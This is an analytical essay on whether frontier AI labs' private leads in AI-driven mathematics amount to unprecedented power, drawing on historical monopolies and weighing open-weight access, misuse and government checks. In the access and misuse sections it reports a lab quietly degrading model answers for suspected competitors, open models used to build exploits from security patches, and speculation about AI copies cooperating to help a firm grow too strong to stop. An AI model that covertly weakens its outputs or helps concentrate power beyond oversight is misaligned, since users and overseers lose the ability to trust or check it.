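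Citations are an imperfect measure because they count links between patents, not how useful the inventions were. The decree also kept Bell out of new industries, which alone may have encouraged start-ups. But the lack of any gain in telephone equipment supports the economists' explanation that a free licence does little for a company that cannot reach customers.

The government originally wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. The Department of Defense lobbied against this because it considered Bell vital to national defence, and AT&T stayed whole until another antitrust case broke it up in 1984. A lab whose models the armed forces depend on might get similar protection.

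### Celera's two years with the human genome

Celera was formed in 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years, in competition with the public Human Genome Project. The public project put its data online within 24 hours of producing it. Celera published a draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing, but kept contractual rights over the genes that only it had sequenced. It charged large fees for its data, and any firm that used the data to make a commercial discovery had to negotiate a licence.

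These rights lasted at most two years, because by 2003 the public project had resequenced all of Celera's genes, which put them in the public domain. Everyone had known in advance that this would happen.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2010) compared subsequent research on Celera's genes with research on other genes sequenced in the same year. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes, or about 6%.

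| Outcome by 2009 | Genes held by Celera | Other genes sequenced in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | About 3% | 5.4% |

The gap of more than 40% on both measures could be misleading, because Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with. Heidi Williams therefore ran two further tests. She checked whether research on a gene increased after Celera lost its rights, and she compared the Celera genes held for longer with those held for less time. All the tests gave roughly consistent results, and she concluded that Celera's rights had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

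The damage was still visible in 2009, six years after the last of Celera's rights ended. A researcher who chose a different gene in 2001 may have built a career on it and had no reason to switch. Similarly, a mathematics student who abandons a field because a lab seems too far ahead may not return when a public model catches up.

Celera may still have done more good than harm. After it entered the race, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought Celera was the reason. If Celera's genes would otherwise have attracted an average amount of research, a loss of 20 to 30% on 6% of genes is less than 2% of research on all genes. Getting the whole genome two years earlier could easily have been worth more. Heidi Williams does not try to settle this, but she suggests that society might have done better to pay Celera a lump sum and make its genes public.

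The labs have an even stronger defence, because many of the proofs of 2026 would not exist without their models. They also attach no licence to the theorems they publish. Their internal models are a closer parallel to Celera's data than the published theorems are.

### AlphaFold 3 and the chess engines

AlphaFold is a series of AI models that predict the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and biologists adopted it widely. In May 2024 the company and its sister firm Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* without the code. The new model could also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs, which Isomorphic Labs develops. Other scientists could use the model only through a website that at first allowed ten predictions a day and did not let them test their own new drug molecules.

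About 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that nobody could properly check the work or build on it, and that *Nature* had not applied its own policy on sharing code. Within days DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use, and it did so in November. Academics could request the weights, but companies still could not use them.

By that time outsiders had built their own versions. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model in September, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, free even for commercial use. They could do this because DeepMind had described its method in detail and the training data came largely from a public archive of protein structures. Training such a model is also fairly cheap. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026) estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost less than $1 million to train.

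DeepMind's lead therefore lasted four to six months. The protest got academics access to the original. The copies mattered more to drug companies, which DeepMind did not intend to help.

In chess, the first lead lasted longer. IBM's Deep Blue, a computer with 480 specially designed chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine. In 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on an ordinary personal computer. By the early 2010s Stockfish, which anyone can download for free, played better than any human.

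DeepMind regained the lead for a private company in December 2017, when its AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins and no losses. Critics said the conditions had put Stockfish at a disadvantage. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but it published the method, and volunteers used it to build Leela Chess Zero on donated computers. The volunteers caught up about 17 months after AlphaZero's match, in May 2019, when Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the leading championship for chess programs.

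Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* finds hope for mathematics in chess, which is "actually thriving" among humans although machines play better, and concludes that mathematicians would be unwise to reject AI completely. But people can enjoy a chess game that a machine would win, while mathematicians need theorems that nobody has proved yet. Chess players also have free use of the best programs. Even the strongest chess program is useful to its owner only for winning at chess, which is a good reason not to take comfort from this case about more general models.

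### Railroads and the price of access

Railroad companies got their power from owning the only practical way to move goods to and from many towns, not from secret knowledge. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI crash could resemble the railroad crashes of the nineteenth century and let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

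Wheeler had made the railroad comparison a year earlier in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centres. From 1862 the US government gave railroad companies land and cheap loans. It negotiated low rates for its own freight but got no such promise for farmers. Shipping goods a short distance from a town with one railroad could cost up to twice as much per unit of weight as shipping them farther on a route with competition. Congress did not create a commission to stop such discrimination until 1887. Wheeler wants anyone who takes public money for AI computing to offer access on fair and equal terms from the start.

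Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, cites an estimate that US spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Railroad building accounted for 2.24% a year between 1870 and 1890. He worries less about freight rates than about politics, because railroad fortunes helped corrupt American government for decades.

Kshirsagar points out in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that farmers gained a great deal from the railroads, even though seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track by the early 1900s. These groups could not capture most of the wealth the railroads created. They charged by weight and distance rather than by how much a farmer earned, under rules that regulators eventually enforced. They could see little of what happened on a farm and would have found it hard to enter farming.

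Kshirsagar argues that AI lacks these limits. No regulator caps the price of a model, its supplier can see how customers use it, and the supplier often sells competing products. Tristan Buckmaster's experience fits this description. A railroad was unlikely to compete with the farmers whose wheat it carried, but OpenAI was working on fluid equations while Buckmaster put his drafts on the same subject into its tools. OpenAI denies that it looked at the drafts.

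The benefits of finished mathematics, however, spread more easily than those of the railroads. A lab cannot charge anyone for using a theorem it has published, and the theorem does not wear out. Kshirsagar's concern applies better to the models and to the chips they run on, which he expects to last only one to three years. Railroad track, by contrast, was still useful to the next owner decades after a bankruptcy.

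### The East India Company

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, compares AI companies to the East India Company, which conquered much of India, in a Bloomberg column published by ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). The East India Company minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Its soldiers swore loyalty to the company. It raised taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

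The state gave the company these powers through a royal charter, which allowed it to wage war and run colonies from the start, as DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* explains. The economist Dan Bogart attributes the stability of its trading monopoly to a partnership with the government that lasted until 1813. No government has given an AI lab the right to use force. The precedent therefore supports nonplus's worry about a company that teams up with a head of government more than the idea of a company acting alone.

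It also took Parliament 85 years to go from first rescuing the East India Company to fully controlling it. The company received its charter in 1600 and conquered Bengal in 1757. According to the timeline in *Corporate sovereign awakening and the making of modern state sovereignty*, a financial crisis followed in 1770, and Parliament rescued the company in 1773 in return for more oversight, which it increased again in 1784. The company stopped trading in 1833, and Britain took over its land and army in 1858, a year after the Indian rebellion began. Parliament had the most leverage when the company ran out of money. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes using a similar moment to turn the two labs into public agencies.

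Mukunda writes that nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held East India Company stock or took its pay in the 1770s. He compares this to the $29 million that AI billionaires spent on one congressional primary in New York. But the winner of that primary had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so the money bought less influence than the East India Company's did. Mukunda thinks the spending may still have frightened other politicians.

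Distance made the East India Company hard to control. A letter from London took about half a year to reach India, and the company's employees there took advantage of the delay to trade for their own profit. A lab's staff work within reach of the courts, but outsiders may know as little about an internal model as Parliament knew about Bengal. A lab would have less trouble with disobedient staff if AI did most of the work. A reader makes this point in a comment on the forum post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, expecting copies of one AI to cooperate much better than people do. That would remove one of the limits on the size of organisations.

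### When private leads did little harm

The damage from these leads varied greatly. Outsiders suffered least when the leading company published its work, had strong rivals, could not prevent cheap copying, or was required by law to share.

| Case | Published? | Strong rivals? | Cheap to copy? | Forced to share? | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs | Yes | Not in telephones | Yes, but patents prevented it | From 1956 | Lasting in telephone equipment, less elsewhere after 1956 |
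| Celera | Yes, with restrictions | The public project | No | No | 20 to 30% less later work on its genes |
| AlphaFold 3 | The method but not the code | Several | Yes | No | A delay of about six months |
| Chess engines | The method but not AlphaZero itself | Many | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Railroads | Not applicable | None on many routes | No | Weakly from 1887 | High prices for decades |
| East India Company | Not applicable | The law kept them out until 1813 | No | No | Conquest and ruinous taxes |

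Six cases are too few to prove which condition matters most, and people remember famous cases better than ordinary ones. Still, publication alone did not prevent harm in the Celera and Bell cases, because both companies could stop others from using what they had published. In the two cases with the least harm, outsiders could build their own substitute.

The frontier labs meet the first condition for theorems but not for the models that prove them. DeepMind published enough about AlphaFold 3 for others to copy it, whereas OpenAI has not described how it trained its internal model. The explanations of individual proofs are also incomplete. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's August release included Lean proofs and the model's reconstruction of how it had found each one. He called this a decent level of transparency, but the release did not include the prompts.

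The labs also publish because doing so currently benefits them. Windows on Theory describes how Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century won jobs through equation-solving duels and therefore kept their formulas secret. Scipione del Ferro solved a type of cubic equation around 1515, but the solution did not appear in a book until 1545. A lab would have a similar reason to keep a result secret if using it was worth more than the publicity from publishing it.

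Rivalry is the condition the labs meet best. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook each other within months on the same problems, and neither can charge whatever it likes while the other sells a similar model. This rivalry could end if Wheeler is right about a crash. The surviving lab would hire its rival's staff and buy its computers cheaply, and there might be no competitor left to overcome a lead that now lasts only a few months.

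The biggest difference between the labs and DeepMind in 2024 is that the labs' models cost far more to copy. Zuckerman puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions. That is far more than a university group or volunteers could raise, and hundreds or thousands of times the cost of AlphaFold 2, if that was $1 million. Mathematicians have an equivalent of the public protein archive, because Lean and its library are free and a computer can use them to score a model's attempts at proofs. This reduces the cost of suitable training data but not the cost of chips. Open-weight models also help, though they still trail the labs' best.

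Nobody has forced the labs to share their models, but Cotra's proposal that they sell every model they use internally resembles the 1956 decree. The evidence from Bell suggests that the proposal would help mathematicians and biologists, who could use a model as soon as they had access to it, much as electronics start-ups used Bell's patents. It might do little for a company that wanted to compete with OpenAI in selling AI, because OpenAI would still have the customers, the data centres and the next model.

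A similar order for AI would also have to come much faster. The Bell lawsuit took seven years, long enough for 28 successive three-month leads. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, argue that antitrust enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. The Bell decree covered patents the company already had. An AI order would need to apply to each new model automatically, or it would free only models that the lab had already replaced.

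### Whether "unprecedented" is the right word

Earlier companies had more money relative to the economy, and more force, than the labs have now. AT&T's revenue in 1956 was about 1% of US GDP. According to the forum post on escape velocity, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, but the higher figure is still only about 0.15% of US GDP. Some earlier companies also had armies, which no lab has. By these measures, the power of the labs in 2026 has precedents, and some of them were much worse.

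It is harder to find a precedent for the breadth of the capability. Celera had data on one genome, and DeepMind had a model of proteins. Bell Labs covered a wider range than mathematics, from radio astronomy to computing, but it needed thousands of people and decades. It also employed only about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers, so every field it entered had experts elsewhere. OpenAI's autumn model produced new results in most areas of mathematics within six weeks of the start of its training. No earlier company, and no government agency whose history is public, had a single tool that could produce new results across a whole science.

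Cotra and the forum post give speed as the reason for expecting unprecedented power. The post argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon succeeded while they moved faster than their enemies could form alliances, and usually failed once they slowed down. A company could become too strong to stop if it gained power faster than its rivals and governments could recognise the danger and unite. The post considers this far less likely if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years.

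So far, speed has hurt the labs as much as it has helped them. They made discoveries faster than Bell Labs did but lost their leads in months, while AT&T kept its telephone monopoly for most of a century. Fast progress would favour the leader only if rivals could not keep pace, as Cotra expects will happen once AI does most AI research. Until then, "unprecedented" fairly describes the breadth of the labs' mathematical capability but overstates the power they have gained from it.

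## Open, partial and closed access to AI models

Outsiders copied AlphaFold 3 within months, but few organisations can afford to build a substitute for a frontier model. Most mathematicians therefore depend on the access AI companies give them. A company can keep a model to itself, publish everything needed to rebuild it, or do something in between.

| Access | What a mathematician can do | What the company can still do | Effect on the capability lead |
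|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Read and check published results | Hide the model, its failures and any unpublished results | None |
| Selective access | Use the model, if the company agrees | Choose the users, set the terms and possibly see their work | A few partners share it |
| Paid public use | Try any permitted problem they can pay for | Change or withdraw the model, refuse requests and record what users type | Shrinks to whatever the lab has built since |
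| Open weights | Run, study and retrain the model | Withhold the training data and methods | Ends for that model |
| Open weights with data and code | Also search the training data and, with enough chips, rebuild the model | Keep its next model private | Ends for that model, and rivals learn the method |

Outsiders get only the results of an internal model. A mathematician can check a Lean proof from such a model but cannot ask the model to explain a step or try a different version of the theorem.

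### Selective access and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with an internal Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the start-up ran its own research software on its own infrastructure, using several copies of the model. The software had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean confirmed it. PSI then gave the software related problems, and while working on these it improved the result twice.

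The conjecture came out of a question about how many times a computer has to look at its input. Suppose the input is a long string of random bits and the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about it. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the conjecture implies that, for most inputs, the quantum computer cannot need exponentially fewer looks than the ordinary one.

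An older theorem turns the question into one about polynomials. If a quantum computer takes T looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives this example with four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

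Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. To estimate f, an ordinary computer should read x₄ first, because that narrows the possible values of f from between 0.1 and 0.9 to a range 0.3 wide.

Under the conjecture, a polynomial of this kind always has a fairly influential bit, unless its value barely varies. PSI proved that, for a fixed variance, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the string, but it can be very small. When T is 10, d is at most 20 and the guaranteed influence is only about one in 64 million, ignoring constants. An ordinary computer can keep reading influential bits until the answer is nearly settled, and the number of bits it needs to read grows only like a fixed power of T.

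PSI's access put it ahead of people who had worked on the problem for much longer. In August, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan proved a special case of the limit on quantum speedups. PSI probably had the full proof by mid-October, because Aaronson heard about it several weeks before the announcement on 6 November. The four researchers then read PSI's proof and wrote an exposition for experts. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. He mentions graduate students who had built their research around it, and they could not have bought access to the model.

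Other researchers can check the theorem but cannot repeat the experiment. PSI did not name the model, and Anthropic did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, according to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026). Nobody outside the two companies can therefore tell whether a model now on sale could have produced the proof. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried the conjecture, so he was surprised that the company's October release did not include it. If OpenAI did try it, Anthropic's model or PSI's software may have succeeded where OpenAI's model failed, but OpenAI did not publish a list of the problems its model failed to solve.

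How much of PSI's work Anthropic could see depends on their agreement. PSI could keep its software private by running it on its own computers. But a lab rarely shares the weights of an unreleased model, so PSI probably had to send its requests to Anthropic's servers. A partner in that position has to trust the lab with unpublished work, as Tristan Buckmaster did.

### What a company controls after it starts selling a model

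Once a lab sells access to a model, mathematicians no longer need its approval for each project, but the lab can still change the model without telling anyone. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy that let Anthropic quietly make some answers worse when a customer appeared to be using the model to train a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it.

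That policy was not directed at mathematicians, but a similar one could mislead them. A mathematician who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may conclude that the problem is too hard, instead of trying another model as they could if the company had refused the request.

How much a mathematician loses by not having the best model also depends on their research area. The mathematics blogger tasmin points out in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* that models' abilities vary from problem to problem, and a model that proves one hard theorem may write nonsense about an easier one. A mathematician whose problems suit the newest model loses a lot without it, while a colleague in another area may lose almost nothing.

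Selling a model also helps the lab's rivals, who can study its answers and sometimes train on them. The lab's lead is then mainly what it has built since, usually one to three months of work at OpenAI.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far it trailed the closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka took the day its weights became public and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which uses the same scale over time.

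| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The five lags average 107 days. Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months on its own capabilities index for the period since January 2026.

Kimi scored 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so by 3 December Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days. It had grown only because 29 days had passed since Moonshot released the weights. The lag increases by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points.

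The gap between open and closed models may be larger than it appears on public tests, because developers can prepare a model for questions that are already published. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks written after January 2025, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably a better measure of how a model handles new problems. The analysis may predate the latest Kimi model.

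All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that anyone can buy. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Labs release their internal models after one to three months, and including this delay puts open-weight models about four to six months behind the labs' best. If labs kept their models internal for longer, open-weight models would appear to catch up, even though the real gap might be growing.

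There is less evidence about mathematics. The closest useful comparison is the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, in which the two open-weight models solved about half as many problems as GPT-6 Astra. That suggests the gap is larger in research work than in general use. But the test did not include Kimi, so it may understate what the best open-weight model can do.

Open weights make a fairer test possible. A downloaded copy does not change, so it cannot have learned a proof published after the download. Mathematicians could disconnect Kimi K3.1 Pro from the internet and give it problems that AI models solved after 4 November, when its weights came out. They could not do this reliably with a closed model, because its developer might update it.

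A three-month lag hurts mathematicians more than most other users. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, says these are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. A programmer can still use an ability that arrives three months late, since there is always more code to write, but only one person or model can be the first to prove a theorem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, its October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis all came within the 93 days that separated Kimi from the closed models.

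Open-weight developers also need chips to keep up. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The company wrote on its Kimi blog that this training used substantially more computing than before and covered hundreds of kinds of task. A company that cannot buy or rent enough chips can still publish its weights, but its model will be weaker. Chinese developers are especially exposed to chip shortages because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022.

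### Weights with data and code

Definitions of "open" vary. RedMonk (2026), a firm that studies software developers, calls a model fully open if it has a recognised open-source licence. The licence sets out what users may do with the weights, but it does not require the developer to publish the training data.

If developers published their training data and code as well, mathematicians could check whether a model had already seen a proof that it appeared to discover. They could also search the data for their own unpublished drafts, as Buckmaster might want to do with OpenAI's data. A developer might have good reasons not to publish the data, because it can include private text and material whose owners have not agreed to its publication.

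The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for its OLMo models, but the models are small. The largest version of OLMo 3, from late 2025, has 32 billion parameters, about 1% as many as Kimi K3. Anyone can learn from how the institute trained it, but few people would choose it for research mathematics over a frontier model.

### Proposals for wider access

According to Capucci, AGMAI suggested giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. This would answer the complaint that most scientists cannot use them, but it would not remove the burden of reading thousands of new proofs and might increase their number.

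Equitable access would be expensive if it covered serious research. OpenAI promised free access for up to 200,000 researchers. If each used 20 million tokens on a single problem, the access would be worth $160 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price. A lab could instead offer a fixed amount of computing and let a committee of independent mathematicians choose the projects, much as astronomers share large telescopes. The committee could also distribute time on internal models.

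After First Proof's first test in February, its organisers announced a second round that would require access and transparency from every AI company taking part, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. This requirement works only if companies want the publicity or credibility of an independent test. A company that objects to the requirement can announce its own results, as OpenAI did in October.

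Other proposals would make mathematicians less dependent on the labs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out on 2 June with the support of the International Mathematical Union. A 16-person working group wrote it after a conference in Leiden in September 2025. They want universities, countries and international bodies to pay for public computing, including clusters that can train and run AI models. They also want public laboratories for automated mathematics that are financially and administratively independent of industry.

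Alper and colleagues worry particularly about researchers who cannot get the tools and those who refuse to use tools from companies whose values they do not share. They ask mathematicians to consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would be enough, and whether their values might be "worth a delay in obtaining results". A professor with a permanent job can accept a delay more easily than a postdoc whose competitors will not wait.

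The declaration reflects the technology of May 2026, before most of the year's famous proofs. It warns governments not to believe the hype about what companies' products can do. This was reasonable advice about press releases, but the proofs that followed strengthened the case for public computing, because researchers without access to the companies' models lose more as those models improve.

In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days. One of the meeting's five working groups covered open-source tools, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). The participants' main recommendations include connected repositories of mathematics, reusable libraries of formal proofs and shared resources for large collaborations. The participants also want to preserve ways of contributing to mathematics without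 AI.

The participants favour lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, with mathematicians guiding the work. Their ten main recommendations do not include a call for the labs to release their models. Open libraries help everyone who writes Lean proofs, including the labs, which can use them to train models. On their own, these libraries would do little to close the gap between internal and public models.

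One of the summit's smaller suggestions is that departments could let job candidates leave future research plans out of their research statements. The report does not give a reason, but this would protect young mathematicians from having to reveal good problems to readers who might have access to a better AI model.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a broader case for open research. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work with the best AI only if a few companies let them. He proposes a research commons, a shared organisation with its own computing, models and staff, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He rejects "openness at all costs" and accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

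He argues that openness would make AI safer because more researchers would find more mistakes. He compares AI with medicine and aviation, which improved because people could challenge assumptions openly. The comparison works well for errors that a researcher can report and a company can fix, but it is weaker for a dangerous ability in published weights, because reporting the problem does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

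Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, and he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. The $15 million that the Simons Foundation and its partners announced for mathematics would cover at most 1.5% of that. Konwinski hopes that having less money would push researchers towards methods the labs have overlooked, which may happen but can't be relied on. A commons that started from existing open weights would need far less money than one that trained a model from scratch.

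### Misuse of open models

The main argument for keeping models closed is that criminals can use open ones. A lab that keeps its model closed can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and ban a customer. If someone runs downloaded weights on their own computer, nobody else can see what they ask for or shut off their access.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models or with AI access bought from illegal resellers. AI let them attack faster, at lower cost and for longer.

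This is evidence of harm, but it does not show how much came from open weights. The resellers' customers accessed models without the owner's permission, so keeping weights private did not stop them. The rise also began before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness among those attackers exploited, and said the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Organisations that install updates promptly and follow other basic security advice can still stop many of these attacks.

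Attackers can also learn from updates, because developers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before they send the update to users. An attacker can study the fix to find the flaw it corrects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks this way for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Developers could reduce the risk by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, whether attackers use open or closed models.

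Moonshot tried to make its model less useful to attackers before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

The model's failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded on about four tasks out of five. Removing the material erased about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The rest probably came largely from better general programming ability, which Moonshot's customers want. Someone with the weights could also train the model on attack material again. Moonshot's account of the problem nevertheless gives other developers a measured result to improve on, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found its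 frankness unusual for a product launch.

### Whether mathematics can be opened separately

Mathematicians want a model that can prove theorems, but few need one that can break into computers. In principle, a developer could release the first ability and withhold the second. How well this would work depends on how much the two abilities overlap.

The knowledge needed for ordinary hacking overlaps only partly with the knowledge needed for mathematics. An attacker needs to know how particular programs work and how earlier attacks succeeded, which most mathematicians don't need to know. Moonshot's result suggests that leaving this knowledge out helps a little. To find out whether doing so makes a model worse at mathematics, a developer would have to compare the filtered and unfiltered versions on mathematical problems as well as on hacking tests. If the filtered version proved just as many theorems,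 mathematicians would have little reason to object.

The overlap is much larger for code-breaking. Claude's attack on HAWK used the same kinds of algebra and number theory that mathematicians study for their own sake. Removing lattices from a model's training would make it less useful to many people who have no interest in encryption. A strong enough model might also rediscover the missing ideas from the mathematics that remained.

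A specialised model could avoid some of this difficulty. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. It is of little use for breaking into a hospital's network. But OpenAI said its disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from a general-purpose model, so a specialised model may also be less capable at mathematics.

A lab could also let people use a model without releasing its weights. For example, any mathematician could submit a statement in Lean and receive a proof if the lab's internal model found one. The lab could refuse statements that amounted to an attack on a cipher in use. This would give mathematicians much of what they want from an internal model without making its hacking skills available.

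But the lab would still see every problem and could use the screening as an excuse to reject work that helped a competitor. An independent organisation could do the screening instead. It would make mistakes, because a theorem's uses are not always obvious in advance. Cryptographers connected the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attacks on some lattices only after OpenAI had announced it. Screening could stop someone from requesting a known kind of attack but would probably miss some results that later turned out to be dangerous.

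### Who can afford to run an open model

Open weights are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, almost three times the memory of the computer Kevin Buzzard borrowed to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ordinary memory would also be very slow for running the model. An Nvidia H200, a chip designed for AI, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least ten of them just to hold the weights. A university could buy such a machine, but few individual mathematicians could.

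Most people would pay someone else to run the model. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. The table applies both prices to the amounts of computing OpenAI used in the autumn, treating all tokens as output.

| Task | Tokens | Cost with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cost with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem | 1 to 20 million | $10 to $200 | $40 to $800 |
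| 4,000 problems | 4 to 80 billion | $40,000 to $800,000 | $160,000 to $3.2 million |
| The Navier–Stokes effort | 130 billion | $1.3 million | $5.2 million |

These are the costs of attempting the problems, and Kimi would probably solve fewer of them. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives a speed of 77 tokens a second. At that speed, a single agent would need about three days to produce 20 million tokens. Anyone who wanted results sooner would have to run many agents at once, as OpenAI did.

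Even at Kimi's prices, few departments could afford to try thousands of problems. Releasing the weights therefore helps someone with one good problem much more than someone who wants to search a whole field. The companies that own the most chips would keep their advantage in large searches even if every model were open.

Open weights reduce a company's power to refuse users. If Anthropic refuses to serve a mathematician, nobody else can legally offer the same Claude model without Anthropic's agreement. If a model's weights are open and the licence allows it, the mathematician can use the model through another company or a university with enough chips. Competition between these providers can also lower the price. A mathematician who worries that a provider might use unpublished drafts in its own research can choose one that does no mathematics.

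This protection covers only the models that developers have already released. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and nothing obliges it to publish those of the next model. A public computing centre of the kind the Leiden Declaration proposes could keep running K3.1 Pro indefinitely. But if Moonshot and Amazon stopped releasing weights, the centre would fall further behind unless it could afford to train its own models.

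## Governments, auditors and employees as checks on the labs

An open-weight model lets mathematicians do some of their work without a lab, but it does not show them what the lab is doing with its internal models. Governments, auditors and the labs' own employees have a better chance of finding out. The argument that labs have dangerous power assumes that nobody outside could stop a lab from using its lead. Stopping a lab would require knowledge of what it had and the authority to act. Most of the checks in place by December 2026 provide only one of these.

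### The June withdrawal and the access framework

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

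The withdrawal shows that a government can take a frontier lab's best products off the market, but Anthropic had already released those models. Export controls cover what a company sends abroad or shares with foreign nationals, so they do not normally stop its American staff from using a model on the company's own computers. If Anthropic's staff kept their access during those 19 days, the order temporarily increased the company's lead over everyone else.

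The access framework is also tied to release, so it may apply too late. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the model behind OpenAI's autumn results, a 30-day window before its release on 17 November would have opened on 18 October. That is 40 days after OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof and 12 days after the 6 October release. The framework would not cover a model that a company never releases. The government may ask for earlier access in private, but outsiders cannot check. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

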